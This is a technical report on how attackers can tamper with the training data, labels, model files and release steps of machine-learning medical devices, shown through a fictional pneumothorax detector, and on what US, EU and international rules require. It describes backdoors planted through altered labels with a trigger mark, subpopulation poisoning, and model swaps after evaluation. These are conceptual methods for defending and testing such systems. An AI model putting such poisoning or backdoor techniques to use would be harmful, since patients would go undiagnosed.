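# Upstream Attacks on Machine-Learning Pipelines in Regulated Medical Software, and How to Test for Them

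## The machine-learning pipeline behind a medical software product

In machine learning, a computer derives a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Hospitals use machine-learning products to read X-rays, heart tracings and other records. Before such a product runs on a ward, hospital staff export patient records, clinicians label them, engineers train a model on them and store it, testers measure its performance, and a release team packages it for installation. Each of these steps is an upstream stage, meaning it comes before the released model serves clinical users. Someone who tampers with records, labels or files at an upstream stage can change what the product does without touching the computers of the hospital that runs it.

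Conventional security testing comes later, at runtime, and examines the finished product's interfaces, accounts, network services and responses to inputs. An upstream attack differs from a runtime attack in where the attacker's change enters, which may happen months before a patient is harmed. If someone alters a label in March, the attack is upstream even if the first missed diagnosis occurs in November.

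The worked examples from here on use a single fictional device, and its figures are illustrative. The software flags suspected pneumothorax (air in the space around the lung, which can make the lung collapse) on chest X-rays. Its manufacturer trained the model on 200,000 images from five hospitals and tested it on 2,000 held-out studies, where a study is one X-ray examination. Of these studies, 400 are positive, meaning they show a pneumothorax. The manufacturer retrains the model every quarter, and the software runs on servers inside the hospitals that use it.

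### What makes software a medical device

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on what it is for. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authority only over software functions that meet the legal definition of a device. Congress has excluded several kinds of software from that definition, including hospital administration tools, electronic patient records and lifestyle apps with no link to disease. It also excluded some decision-support software, on condition that a health professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. According to Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*, this last exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images, so the pneumothorax detector is a device even though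 a radiologist makes the diagnosis.

FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). It has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service, most of them through the 510(k) route. In this route, a manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on the market. FDA judges the device at one point in time and presumes that it will stay largely the same, which is a poor fit for a model retrained every quarter. FDA can therefore authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) for specified later changes, and the manufacturer needs no new submission for a change that follows the plan.

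Two regulatory documents describe the pipeline in detail, and both are drafts. One is FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that the agency had made finishing it one of its top priorities for the next twelve months. The other is *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where national regulators work out common positions. Both distinguish the model, a mathematical construct that turns new input into a prediction, from the device, the whole product that contains it. The distinction matters for security because an attacker can corrupt the model while leaving the rest of the device as designed.

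### From hospital archive to installed product

**Collection.** A hospital exports X-rays from its imaging archive, with details such as the scanner type and the patient's age. FDA asks manufacturers to name each contributing site, the period covered and the rules for including or excluding patients. Those rules usually become a database query, and whoever edits the query decides which patients the training data represent.

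**Labelling.** Clinicians then mark each image as showing a pneumothorax or not. The reference standard is the best available account of each patient's true condition, and for X-rays it is often based on agreement among several readers. FDA recommends that annotators work without knowing one another's decisions, and asks for a plan for handling wrong annotations. Labels are commonly stored in a separate table from the images, so editing one cell can change a positive case to a negative one without altering the X-ray.

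Engineers split the labelled data into three sets. The model learns from the training set, and engineers use the tuning set to choose between versions and settings. They keep the test set out of development and use it to measure the finished model's performance. The detector's training and tuning sets come from the 200,000 images, and its test set is the 2,000 studies. If information from the test cases reaches development, which is called train-test leakage, the measured performance comes out too high. FDA therefore wants test data kept away from the developers and, in general, drawn from sites that contributed nothing to development. For the detector, that would mean getting test data from at least a sixth hospital.

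**Training.** A neural network, the usual kind of model for images, contains millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The training program runs the network on an image, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. The result is a file of weights that the network uses to give a new X-ray a score between 0 and 1. Engineers can also start with a pretrained model, whose weights someone else has already fitted to other data, and continue training it on their own images, which is called fine-tuning. This requires less data and computing time, but the manufacturer has not seen how the original weights were produced or handled. IMDRF therefore advises manufacturers to investigate a third-party model's provenance, version history and supplier.

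In federated learning, the images never leave the hospitals. Each hospital trains a copy of the model locally and sends its weight changes to a coordinating server, which combines them into a shared model. This reduces the movement of patient records, but the manufacturer cannot inspect the images and labels behind any hospital's update.

**Storage.** The finished model goes into a model registry, which keeps model versions and records which one is approved for release. The registry stores each version's weights, architecture, preprocessing code, thresholds and configuration, together called the model artefact. The smaller files need as much protection as the weights. If the detector flags every study that scores above 0.5, raising that threshold to 0.7 in a configuration file will make it miss more cases without changing the weights.

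**Evaluation.** Testers run the model on the test set and measure its sensitivity, the share of positive cases it flags, and its specificity, the share of negative cases it does not flag. Suppose the detector flags 360 of the 400 positive studies and 80 of the 1,600 negative ones. Its sensitivity is 90%, its specificity is 95%, and about 82% of its 440 flags are correct. The share of correct flags falls when the condition is rarer. On a ward where one study in a hundred shows a pneumothorax, the same model would flag 90 true cases and 495 false ones in 10,000 studies, so only 15% of its flags would be correct. A hospital that sees mostly false alarms may therefore have a model that is working properly.

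**Packaging and release.** Build engineers combine the approved artefact with the software libraries it needs, the user interface and the links to hospital systems. They then add a digital signature, a value computed from the package with a secret key. The hospital checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one byte of the package has changed since signing. The product can change again during installation. IMDRF distinguishes customisation, where a site chooses from settings the manufacturer has already validated, from localisation, where the model is retrained on local data.

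**Monitoring and retraining.** Once the detector is in use, logs record inputs, outputs and model versions. Some of this material returns to the manufacturer as training data for the next quarter, so the running product is an upstream data source for its next version. IMDRF warns of feedback loops in models that continue to learn after release, where biased outputs shape later inputs. Quarterly retraining carries a slower form of the same risk. If the detector and a hurried radiologist both miss a pneumothorax, the study can come back labelled negative.

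The table sets out custody at each step for the invented detector.

| Step | What is in storage | Who can change it | What people at the next step take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | X-rays, scanner details, export query | Hospital imaging and IT staff, transfer operators | The images are genuine and fit the stated criteria |
| Labelling | Label table, instructions, record of disagreements | Annotators, labelling contractor, database administrators | Each label is the readers' honest finding |
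| Splitting | Lists assigning patients to sets | Data engineers | No test patient is in the development data |
| Training | Code, settings, starting weights, new weights | Machine-learning engineers, server administrators, outside suppliers | The weights came from the approved data and code |
| Registry | Model artefacts, version numbers, approval status | Registry administrators, automated build accounts | The file under a version number is the one that training produced |
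| Evaluation | Test studies, reference labels, metric code, pass marks | Evaluation team, maintainers of the metric code | The score is correct and belongs to this exact model |
| Packaging | Installer, libraries, thresholds, signature | Build engineers, holders of the signing key | The package contains the model that passed |
| Release | Approved package, site settings | Update-server administrators, hospital IT staff | The installed version and settings are the approved ones |
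| Monitoring and retraining | Logs, images, radiologists' corrections | Clinicians, hospital IT staff, monitoring team | The returned data are fit to train the next version |

### Two meanings of "validation"

Machine-learning engineers commonly call the tuning set described above the "validation set". They train several versions of a model, score each on that set and keep the best, so for them validation is part of building the model. Regulators use the word for checking the finished product. FDA's definition, taken from the US quality regulation for devices as it stood in January 2025, is objective evidence that a product can consistently meet the requirements of a specific intended use. This covers users as well as the model, since radiologists must be able to understand the detector's flags and act on them correctly. IMDRF treats testing the model on outside data as separate from the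 clinical evaluation of the whole device.

The confusion can seriously mislead reviewers of test evidence. A supplier may report a "validation sensitivity" of 94% that is the best of fifty attempts on the tuning set. Because the engineers chose the model for that result, the figure will tend to overstate its performance, and a reviewer who reads "validation" in the regulatory sense will mistake a development result for independent proof. The two senses also call for different access rights, because engineers need the tuning set every day but should have no access to the test set. FDA asks manufacturers to avoid the engineers' usage in submissions. From here on, this report uses "validation" only in the regulatory sense.

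### Attack, error and drift

Security specialists sort attacks by what they damage. An attack on integrity changes something that should stay the same, such as a label, a weight or a pass mark. Data poisoning is an integrity attack that deliberately alters training, fine-tuning or feedback data to change what a model learns. An attack on confidentiality discloses something secret, such as the X-rays, the model file, or facts about patients that an outsider infers from the model's behaviour. An attack on availability blocks access to something, for instance when an intruder encrypts the registry a week before the quarterly release. One break-in can do all three, but they need different tests, because a model that leaks patient data may still diagnose accurately.

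Many faults involve no attacker. Tired readers mislabel images, and programmers write bugs. A model can also learn an accidental shortcut. In an FDA example, every diseased case in a data set came from the same instrument, so a model could score well by recognising the instrument. Another fault is drift, which IMDRF describes as a decline in an unchanged model's performance because the patterns behind its original training no longer represent the patients, equipment or practice at a site.

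Natural drift, software bugs and deliberate attacks can cause the same drop in performance. If the detector's sensitivity at one hospital falls from 90% to 80% after a quarterly update, the hospital may have bought a new scanner, the update may contain a bug that inverts the brightness of one image format, or somebody may have altered the labels on that hospital's images. IMDRF acknowledges that people may mistake malicious degradation for natural drift, or believe that it lies within the model's specification. Records such as the scanner's installation date, the history of code changes and the access log of the label table can distinguish these causes. A manufacturer that kept no such records may never find out which one was responsible.

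### A compromised model inside a signed product

Suppose an attacker with access to the label table plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger. Here the trigger is a small mark in the corner of the X-ray, which makes the model give a low score whatever the lung looks like. The engineers train on the altered data without knowing it has been changed. The testers run the 2,000 test studies, none of which carries the mark, and again count 360 of 400 and 1,520 of 1,600. The registry records an approval, the build team signs the package, and the hospital's signature check succeeds because nobody has altered the package since signing. Runtime testers then look for weak passwords, exposed network services and crashes on malformed files, and find none. Encryption and access controls protect the compromised model without removing the backdoor.

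Without poisoning the training data, an intruder might also replace the model file in the registry after evaluation but before packaging. The signature would then cover a model that nobody had tested. A signature ties a package to a key and shows that the contents have not changed since signing, but it does not show where they came from. That requires a provenance record, which is a verifiable account of where data or a model came from and what was done to it.

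Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, go further and describe models compromised before deployment as indistinguishable from sound ones under standard testing. Their paper is a viewpoint article about language models, and the claim is too broad for the detector. An attacker who flipped a large share of the positive labels would probably lower sensitivity enough for the ordinary test to reveal the problem. The claim does fit a careful attack that leaves average performance unchanged. Goh and colleagues also note that when a compromised model malfunctions in use, staff can mistake the upstream defect for a runtime attack. With the detector, they would find a strange mark on an X-ray, search the hospital network for whoever put it there, and quite possibly leave the model in service.

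## What regulators and standards ask manufacturers to secure and test

Manufacturers of medical software must follow statutes and regulations. FDA's final guidance is nonbinding. It describes the agency's current thinking and uses "should" for recommendations, and a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law. FDA publishes draft guidance as a proposal for comment, and professional and industry bodies publish voluntary standards. The binding rules are mostly general, and most of the detail on machine learning is in drafts and voluntary documents, so anyone planning tests needs to know how binding each document is. They also need to know whether it covers the training environment (the data stores, computers and accounts that staff and suppliers use to build a model) or only the finished product.

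### Section 524B of the US device law

Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and it has applied to new submissions since 29 March 2023. It covers "cyber devices", which FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) defines as devices that include software validated, installed or authorised by the manufacturer, can connect to the internet, and have features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. FDA treats a device with a USB or serial port as able to connect, even if the manufacturer never meant it to go online. The pneumothorax detector runs on hospital servers, so it clearly qualifies.

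The manufacturer of a cyber device must give FDA a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after release. It must also maintain processes that provide "reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are cybersecure". It must issue patches for known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular, justified cycle, and patches for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. Failing to maintain these processes or issue these patches is a prohibited act under the statute. The manufacturer must also supply a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the product's software components.

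Whether section 524B covers the training environment depends on what "related systems" means. FDA's examples include other devices, update servers and connections to hospital networks. The list is open-ended, but FDA considers related systems only as far as needed to judge whether the device stays secure when it interacts with them. The server that sends the detector's quarterly updates to hospitals is clearly a related system. A server that collects X-rays from installed detectors for retraining probably is too, because it exchanges data with them. The labelling contractor's database never communicates with an installed detector, so a manufacturer could reasonably argue that it falls outside the section.

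The duties on patches and SBOMs are also hard to apply to models. FDA treats a patch as an action that modifies device code to address a cyber risk, but removing a backdoor from the detector would mean replacing its weights. A cautious manufacturer would treat the replacement as a patch anyway, since the danger to patients is the same. The SBOM would list the library that loads the weights, but FDA describes its contents as software components and their dependencies and does not mention training data or pretrained weights.

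### The quality-system rule in force since February 2026

US device manufacturers must also run a quality management system, a documented set of procedures for designing, making and correcting products. The Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR), which took effect on 2 February 2026, incorporates the 2016 edition of ISO 13485, the international standard for such systems. Most of that standard's requirements are now binding in the United States as a result.

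These requirements apply to how the manufacturer works, so they are closer to the training environment than section 524B is. ISO 13485 requires documented risk management, controlled design and development, and validation of software. Manufacturers must also have controls to ensure that suppliers meet their requirements. For the detector, that duty would naturally cover the labelling contractor and any outside source of pretrained weights. The standard also covers software that a manufacturer uses in production or to run its quality system, which could include a script that calculates a model's sensitivity. FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) addresses this category of software.

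The QMSR is weak on upstream security because it is so general. It does not tell manufacturers to look for poisoned labels, and FDA says only that they "may need to establish" cybersecurity risk management and validation processes "where appropriate". FDA also does not assess compliance with the QMSR when it decides whether a 510(k) device is substantially equivalent to an older one. A manufacturer with poor control of its labelling contractor could therefore obtain clearance and have the problem discovered only at an inspection. According to the consultancy Exponent (2026), FDA's new compliance manual took effect on the same day as the QMSR and includes a section on cybersecurity.

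### FDA's February 2026 cybersecurity guidance

FDA issued its current premarket cybersecurity guidance on 3 February 2026, replacing the June 2025 version. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) notes that FDA revised the guidance to match the new quality rule and classed the revision as Level 2, a category for minor policy changes and clarifications. Manufacturers who followed the 2025 version should therefore find few substantive changes.

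FDA recommends that manufacturers build a threat model, a structured account of what an attacker could target, how they could reach it and what harm could result. The threat model should include risks that enter through the supply chain, manufacturing, deployment and maintenance. This is the guidance's most useful provision for upstream security because a manufacturer can treat data labelling and model training as part of the supply chain or of manufacturing, although FDA does not explicitly say that it should.

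The manufacturer then assesses each risk by how easily someone could exploit the weakness. Ordinary safety engineering estimates how often a fault will occur, but FDA considers that past data cannot predict deliberate attacks. FDA also asks for diagrams and explanations of the system from several viewpoints. One of these, the "multi-patient harm view", covers attacks that could injure many people at once. FDA's example is a set of bedside monitors all restarting together. A backdoored detector also belongs in this view, since every hospital receives the same model.

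FDA recommends that a submission include several kinds of security testing:

- **Security requirements.** The manufacturer shows that it implemented each requirement, for example that the detector refuses an unsigned update.
- **Threat mitigation.** Testers check that the controls work against the threats in the threat model.
- **Vulnerability testing.** This includes fuzz testing, which feeds the product malformed or unexpected inputs, as well as scans for known flaws and attempts to chain several weaknesses together. Testers also analyse the code and compiled components, looking among other things for passwords written into the software.
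- **Penetration testing.** Testers try to find and exploit weaknesses as an attacker would. Their report states their independence and expertise, the scope, duration and methods of the test, and what they found. If an outside firm did the work, FDA wants the firm's original report.

Most of these tests examine the finished product. Fuzz testing might reveal that a damaged X-ray file crashes the detector, and a scan might find an outdated library, but neither would test the model on a valid X-ray with the attacker's mark in the corner. Threat mitigation testing could do so if the manufacturer had included label tampering in its threat model. How far these tests should extend beyond the product is disputed. FDA also recommends repeating security tests after release at intervals that match the risk, such as yearly. The detector gets a new model every quarter, so a yearly test would examine only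 one model in four.

In an appendix on security controls, FDA warns that cryptographic checks can verify the integrity of data but not its validity. If someone alters the detector's labels before the manufacturer computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint of a file), the altered file will pass every later check against that hash.

A more serious gap concerns later changes. FDA's list of changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity includes algorithm changes that leave the architecture, software structure and connectivity the same. Quarterly retraining of the detector fits this description, even when the labels are poisoned, because poisoning doesn't alter the model's architecture or connectivity. If such a change needs a submission, the manufacturer can provide fewer documents: its existing vulnerability plan, a statement about critical vulnerabilities, an account of any it has fixed, and an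 SBOM. FDA says it will consider known cybersecurity concerns for any type of change, but this helps only if someone already knows about the poisoning.

The guidance also leaves most patient privacy issues to other laws. FDA generally does not count the loss of confidential health information as a direct effect on a device's safety, and it refers manufacturers to federal and state law, including the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). A manufacturer could therefore follow the guidance closely without testing whether the detector's outputs reveal whose data was used to train it.

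### The January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices

FDA deals with machine-learning attacks directly in section XII of its January 2025 draft, which it had not finalized by early October 2026. Taylor reports that FDA's priority list for fiscal 2027 includes the draft and is open for comment until 30 November. FDA gives seven examples of AI risks that cyber threats can affect, and the table applies them to the detector.

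| FDA's example | What the attacker does | Where it could happen with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Adds false data or alters genuine data | Hospital exports, the label table, studies returned for retraining |
| Model inversion or stealing | Uses forged or altered data to infer details of the model or copy it | Repeated queries to an installed detector |
| Model evasion | Crafts an input that the model will misclassify | An X-ray sent to an installed detector |
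| Data leakage | Exploits a weakness to reach sensitive data | The training store or a hospital server |
| Overfitting | Makes the model fit its training data too closely, so that it copes badly with altered patient data | Training data or training settings |
| Model bias | Manipulates training data, plants a backdoor, or fine-tunes a biased pretrained model on skewed data | The label table or the starting weights |
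| Performance drift | Shifts the data gradually until predictions become inaccurate | Incoming X-rays and the studies returned for retraining |

Overfitting, bias and drift happen even without an attacker, for example when a model learns an accidental shortcut. FDA includes them because someone could also cause them on purpose.

FDA suggests countering poisoning by validating, authenticating and cleaning data, looking for anomalies, and using integrity checks such as hashes. It also suggests adversarial training, which means training a model on deliberately difficult or manipulated examples. It recommends the same technique against evasion, along with strict input checks, and asks manufacturers to explain any resulting loss of accuracy. Manufacturers should also describe how they prevent data leakage, including by controlling access, encrypting data and removing identifying details.

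FDA's suggestions for countering forged data that cause overfitting or bias are less convincing. Data authentication and continuous performance monitoring are relevant, but FDA also suggests watermarking, which embeds a hidden mark in a model to prove who owns it. A watermark would not show that someone had changed the labels. Differential privacy, also on the list, usually adds calibrated noise during training to limit what a model reveals about any one record. This can limit the influence of a single forged record, but it protects much less against an attacker who changes thousands. Secure multi-party computation lets several hospitals train a model together without showing one another their data, and this secrecy can make a poisoned contribution harder to find.

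FDA wants manufacturers to explain why their security testing is appropriate for the model's risks, and sets a minimum of fuzz testing and penetration testing. Both tests normally examine the running product, so they are poorly suited to the several threats that begin in the training data. A penetration test could include the label table and the model registry, but only if the manufacturer puts them in scope. The required explanation is more useful, because a manufacturer that ran only the minimum tests must say how those tests address data poisoning.

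Elsewhere in the draft, FDA asks for a software version history that identifies any differences between the model the manufacturer tested and the one it released. If someone swapped the detector's model file after evaluation, comparing the two files would expose the change. FDA also suggests that monitoring plans cover corruption in the data pipeline, such as missing values, duplicate records and mismatched data types. These checks catch clumsy tampering, but they would miss a label changed from "positive" to "negative" because both are valid entries.

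### What a predetermined change control plan contains

The detector's quarterly updates are the kind of change that a PCCP can cover. Section 515C of the same Act gives FDA the power to authorise such plans, and the agency explains in a separate final guidance document what one should contain:

- **A description of modifications** sets out the planned changes. For the detector, this might be quarterly retraining on new X-rays from the same five hospitals, with no change to the architecture or intended use.
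- **A modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will make and check each change. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the update procedure, and includes the acceptance criteria that a new model must meet.
- **An impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

FDA reviews the plan as part of a marketing submission, and a change that departs from it may need a separate submission. The plan therefore covers upstream stages in some detail, including collecting new data and testing each new model. But it is mainly meant to keep the device safe and effective as it changes, and a protocol can meet that aim on paper while assuming that no one has tampered with the data.

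An authorised plan lets a manufacturer release models trained on new data without FDA reviewing each update. An attacker who alters the labels in one quarter's data therefore only needs to get the resulting model past the manufacturer's own acceptance test. The manufacturer can make this harder by writing security checks into the protocol, such as requiring two people to approve any label change or requiring a provenance record for every batch of images. If FDA authorises a plan with these checks, an update that skips them does not follow the plan.

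### AAMI CR515 and the IMDRF draft

The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards body, published *CR515:2025*, a consensus report specifically on the cybersecurity of machine-learning devices. AAMI chose this format, which is shorter than a full standard, because the threats were developing quickly. The report covers threats from data collection through design and deployment to use and maintenance, so it includes the training environment. AAMI (2026) announced on 24 March that FDA had recently added the report to its database of recognised consensus standards. Manufacturers can cite a recognised document in a submission, but recognition does not make it compulsory.

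CR515 describes 15 types of threat, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*. The law firm's examples include poisoning training data or a model's parameters, which can degrade performance or plant a backdoor, and compromising machine-learning libraries or other third-party components. They also include crafting misleading inputs or changing the model's predictions at runtime, and extracting training information through model inversion or membership inference (working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data). Hogan Lovells says CR515 supplements SW96, AAMI's general standard for managing security risk, by adding advice on threat modelling and on controls for each stage of a device's life.

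IMDRF states that its April 2026 draft, N93, is neither regulation nor guidance, and each country decides whether to use it. The draft's cybersecurity section nonetheless deals more directly with upstream work than FDA's final guidance does. IMDRF calls it essential to map data sources and to control data suppliers and labellers through the quality system, partly to prevent poisoning from outside. It also lists ways to protect development data, including separate systems, access control, logging, anomaly detection and periodic audits. Under quality management, it adds that configuration control should keep training data and model versions traceable.

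For models that continue to learn after release, IMDRF asks manufacturers to consider who handles the incoming data and how they validate it, and gives manufacturers the main responsibility for that validation. It also suggests updating models only in batches and checking performance after each one. The detector's quarterly schedule already works this way. The cybersecurity section does not provide a test method or specify how many labels to re-examine, what kind of anomaly should stop a release, or how large a fall in performance should start an investigation.

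### What FDA reviewers ask in practice

Non-binding documents can influence a submission through reviewers' questions. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports a "dramatic increase" in FDA cybersecurity questions specific to AI devices, about subjects such as data management, data poisoning and access to personal data. It adds that FDA's questions often surprise companies whose products never connect to the internet and have, for example, only a USB port. These are the impressions of one firm that sells advice on such submissions, and it gives no counts or comparison period, but the remark about USB ports agrees with FDA's published reading of "cyber device".

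If a 510(k) device has cybersecurity risks that the older device it relies on does not, FDA may ask for more performance data and would probably refuse clearance if the response is inadequate. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) describes FDA's cybersecurity recommendations as non-binding but advises companies to meet the agency's expectations.

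### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, is binding law, and its Annex I requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking account of the development life cycle, risk management (including information security), verification and validation. Manufacturers must also set minimum IT security measures for running the software, including protection against unauthorised access. The development requirement can extend to the training environment because training is part of developing the detector. But like the US quality rule, the regulation does not mention data poisoning.

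The Medical Device Coordination Group, made up of representatives of the member states, explains these requirements in its non-binding guidance, MDCG 2019-16. The guidance, first issued in 2019 for medical devices in general, recommends managing security throughout a product's life. Its test methods include testing of security features, fuzz testing, vulnerability scanning and penetration testing, but it contains no programme of tests for training data or model weights.

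Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is much more specific, and it is the only binding provision discussed here that names poisoning. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of training data or pretrained components, misleading inputs, and attacks on confidentiality. The Act also requires technical documentation of the security measures, the origin of the training data and the labelling procedures. An AI product generally counts as high-risk if it falls under a listed EU product law and needs assessment by an independent body. The detector would qualify because the Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnostic decisions in a class that requires such an assessment.

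These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set start dates of 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses that it lists itself, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2027 for products under existing EU product laws, such as the detector. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, had moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

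How the AI Act applies to medical devices also depends on which section of its Annex I lists the Medical Device Regulation. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A, but for products under Section B laws they take effect only through later measures under those laws. The original Act put the Medical Device Regulation in Section A. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving it to Section B as part of a separate reform of the device rules. A manufacturer planning for August 2028 should therefore check the current text of Annex I before treating Article 15 as directly binding on its product.

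The following table compares the American, European and international documents.

| Source | Legal force | Upstream stage covered | Evidence expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | Binding US statute | Update servers and other systems that interact with the device; FDA's examples do not name training systems | Vulnerability plan, security processes, patches, SBOM |
| Quality Management System Regulation | Binding US regulation since 2 February 2026 | Development, suppliers and production, in general terms | Records of risk management, design, supplier control and validation |
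| FDA cybersecurity guidance, February 2026 | Final guidance, not binding | Supply chain and manufacturing, through the threat model; the tests mostly concern the product | Threat model, risk assessment, architecture views, test reports |
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices, January 2025 | Draft guidance, not binding | Training data, pretrained models and data returned from use | AI-specific threats and controls, fuzz and penetration tests, reasons why the testing is adequate |
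| PCCP | Optional; the manufacturer must follow an authorised plan to use it | Data collection, retraining, evaluation and release of planned updates | Description of modifications, modification protocol, impact assessment |
| AAMI CR515:2025 | Voluntary, recognised by FDA | Data collection through to maintenance | Threat model and risk assessment that cover machine-learning threats |
| IMDRF N93, April 2026 | Draft; neither regulation nor guidance | Data sources, labellers, model versions and retraining | No set submission; maps of data sources, access logs and audits would show that controls exist |
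| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding EU law | Software development, in general terms | Technical documentation on risk management, verification and validation |
| MDCG 2019-16 | EU guidance, not binding | Security across the product's life, with no specific tests for training | Security risk management and results of product security tests |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding EU law; product duties start on 2 August 2028, and direct application to devices depends on Annex I | Training data and pretrained components | Technical documentation on security measures, data origin and labelling |

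## Building a threat model that starts before release

FDA recommends including a threat model in every premarket submission. Manufacturers can choose how to build it, provided the submission explains their choice. The agency also paid MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and the Medical Device Innovation Consortium to write a guide. Their *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021) lists four questions for a team to answer: what it is working on, what can go wrong, what it will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job.

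For a machine-learning product, those questions expand into six steps. The team lists the assets, draws the data flows and trust boundaries, lists who can write to each asset, states what attackers want and can do, traces each attack to a clinical harm, and assigns a control and a test.

Building the threat model needs people who know different parts of the pipeline. In *SecMLOps* (2026), which applies a security framework to pedestrian-detection software, a security engineer ran the sessions, an architect mapped the data flows, and a data scientist identified weaknesses specific to machine learning. For the pneumothorax detector, the team would also need a radiologist, who can say which errors would hurt a patient, and whoever manages the labelling contract.

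### Assets, data flows and trust boundaries

An asset is anything that could change the released model if altered, or expose patients or the manufacturer's secrets if disclosed. Besides obvious assets such as the X-rays, labels and weights, the threat model should include the query that selects patients, the instructions to annotators, the list of excluded studies, the passwords of automated build accounts, and the logs that would reveal tampering.

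The team then draws a data flow diagram, which shows outside parties, processes, data stores and the flows between them. The team also marks trust boundaries where data pass between people or systems that should not automatically trust one another. *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Jaal and Bahsi, 2025) diagrams a healthcare system that collects readings from patients' sensors. The diagram has 25 data flows and six trust boundaries, three of them around the machine-learning stages. It shows the model registry as a data store because the registry answers requests and rarely starts a connection itself. Drawing the registry as an outside party would have hidden the threat of tampering, because the paper's method checks outside parties only for impersonation and denial of responsibility.

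The position of each boundary matters because Jaal and Bahsi examine only elements that exchange data across one and trust everything else. They put a boundary between data preparation and training, since different teams may handle the labelled data. They put none between training and tuning because they assume organisational procedures protect the model there. For simplicity, they also treat labelling as part of data preparation, though they acknowledge that human labellers create more openings for attack. A manufacturer that copied this diagram for the detector would not show the labelling contractor separately, so it should draw labelling as its own process with its own boundary.

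### Who can write to each asset

The team should list each account and what it can change, using the actual permission settings, because an organisation chart will not show a shared password or a former employee's account. The threat is much the same whether the account's owner is malicious or someone has stolen the password.

Insiders such as machine-learning engineers can change training code and weights as part of their jobs, so a malicious change may look like ordinary work. A labelling contractor can change what the model learns without touching the manufacturer's software. If the contractor shares accounts among its staff or hires subcontractors, the manufacturer's logs will show an account name but not who entered the label.

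The hospitals that supply data choose which X-rays to export, and someone there could alter the images first. The manufacturer normally can't see the hospital archive's logs, so its records begin when the files arrive. Its records of pretrained weights and software libraries also begin when it receives the finished files. Cloud administrators can sometimes copy or replace files without using the manufacturer's accounts. Encryption with keys that only the manufacturer holds makes copied files unreadable, and hashes stored elsewhere can reveal a replacement.

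### Attackers' goals and capabilities

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides a standard vocabulary for this step. It classifies attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge of the system. The goals are to break availability, violate integrity or compromise privacy. The taxonomy classifies poisoning that ruins a model's performance on all inputs as an availability attack, whereas this report classifies all poisoning as an integrity attack.

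Their six capabilities are control of the training data, the model, the source code or the inputs after release; access to the model's answers; and a "label limit", which is actually a restriction because the attacker cannot choose the labels. Listing an attacker's capabilities helps a team decide which attacks are possible. The backdoor described earlier requires someone to change training labels and later place a mark on a patient's X-ray. A contractor with access only to the label table could change the labels but not add the mark. The contractor could still carry out the attack if the trigger already appears on some X-rays, as one hospital's side marker might.

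The contractor has a simpler option, subpopulation poisoning, which damages performance on a whole group of cases that share a feature. Vassilev and colleagues report that the number of altered examples needed is proportional to the group's size. For the detector, the group could be small pneumothoraces. The attacker needs no access to the hospitals that use the product.

### From attack to harm, control and test

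For each attack, the team writes down the chain of events from the altered asset to the patient. If someone raises the detector's threshold, the software flags fewer true cases, some X-rays stay lower in the radiologist's queue, and a patient's collapsed lung goes untreated for longer. The radiologist on the team checks each link. Some chains end in a privacy breach or a delayed release instead of an injury, and the team should record those too.

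MITRE and MDIC list four responses to a threat: eliminate, mitigate, accept or transfer it. The manufacturer could eliminate the threat to the threshold by fixing its value inside the signed package, or mitigate it by logging changes and alerting staff. FDA says that a manufacturer should transfer a risk to users only when it knows all the relevant information and has communicated it to them. A hospital that receives the detector cannot inspect the training labels, so the manufacturer could hardly transfer the risk of poisoning to the hospital.

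Each control then needs a test with a pass criterion. FDA asks manufacturers to show how the threat model, risk assessment, SBOM and test reports connect, so a reviewer should be able to trace any upstream threat to the test result that shows its control works.

### Four ways of finding threats

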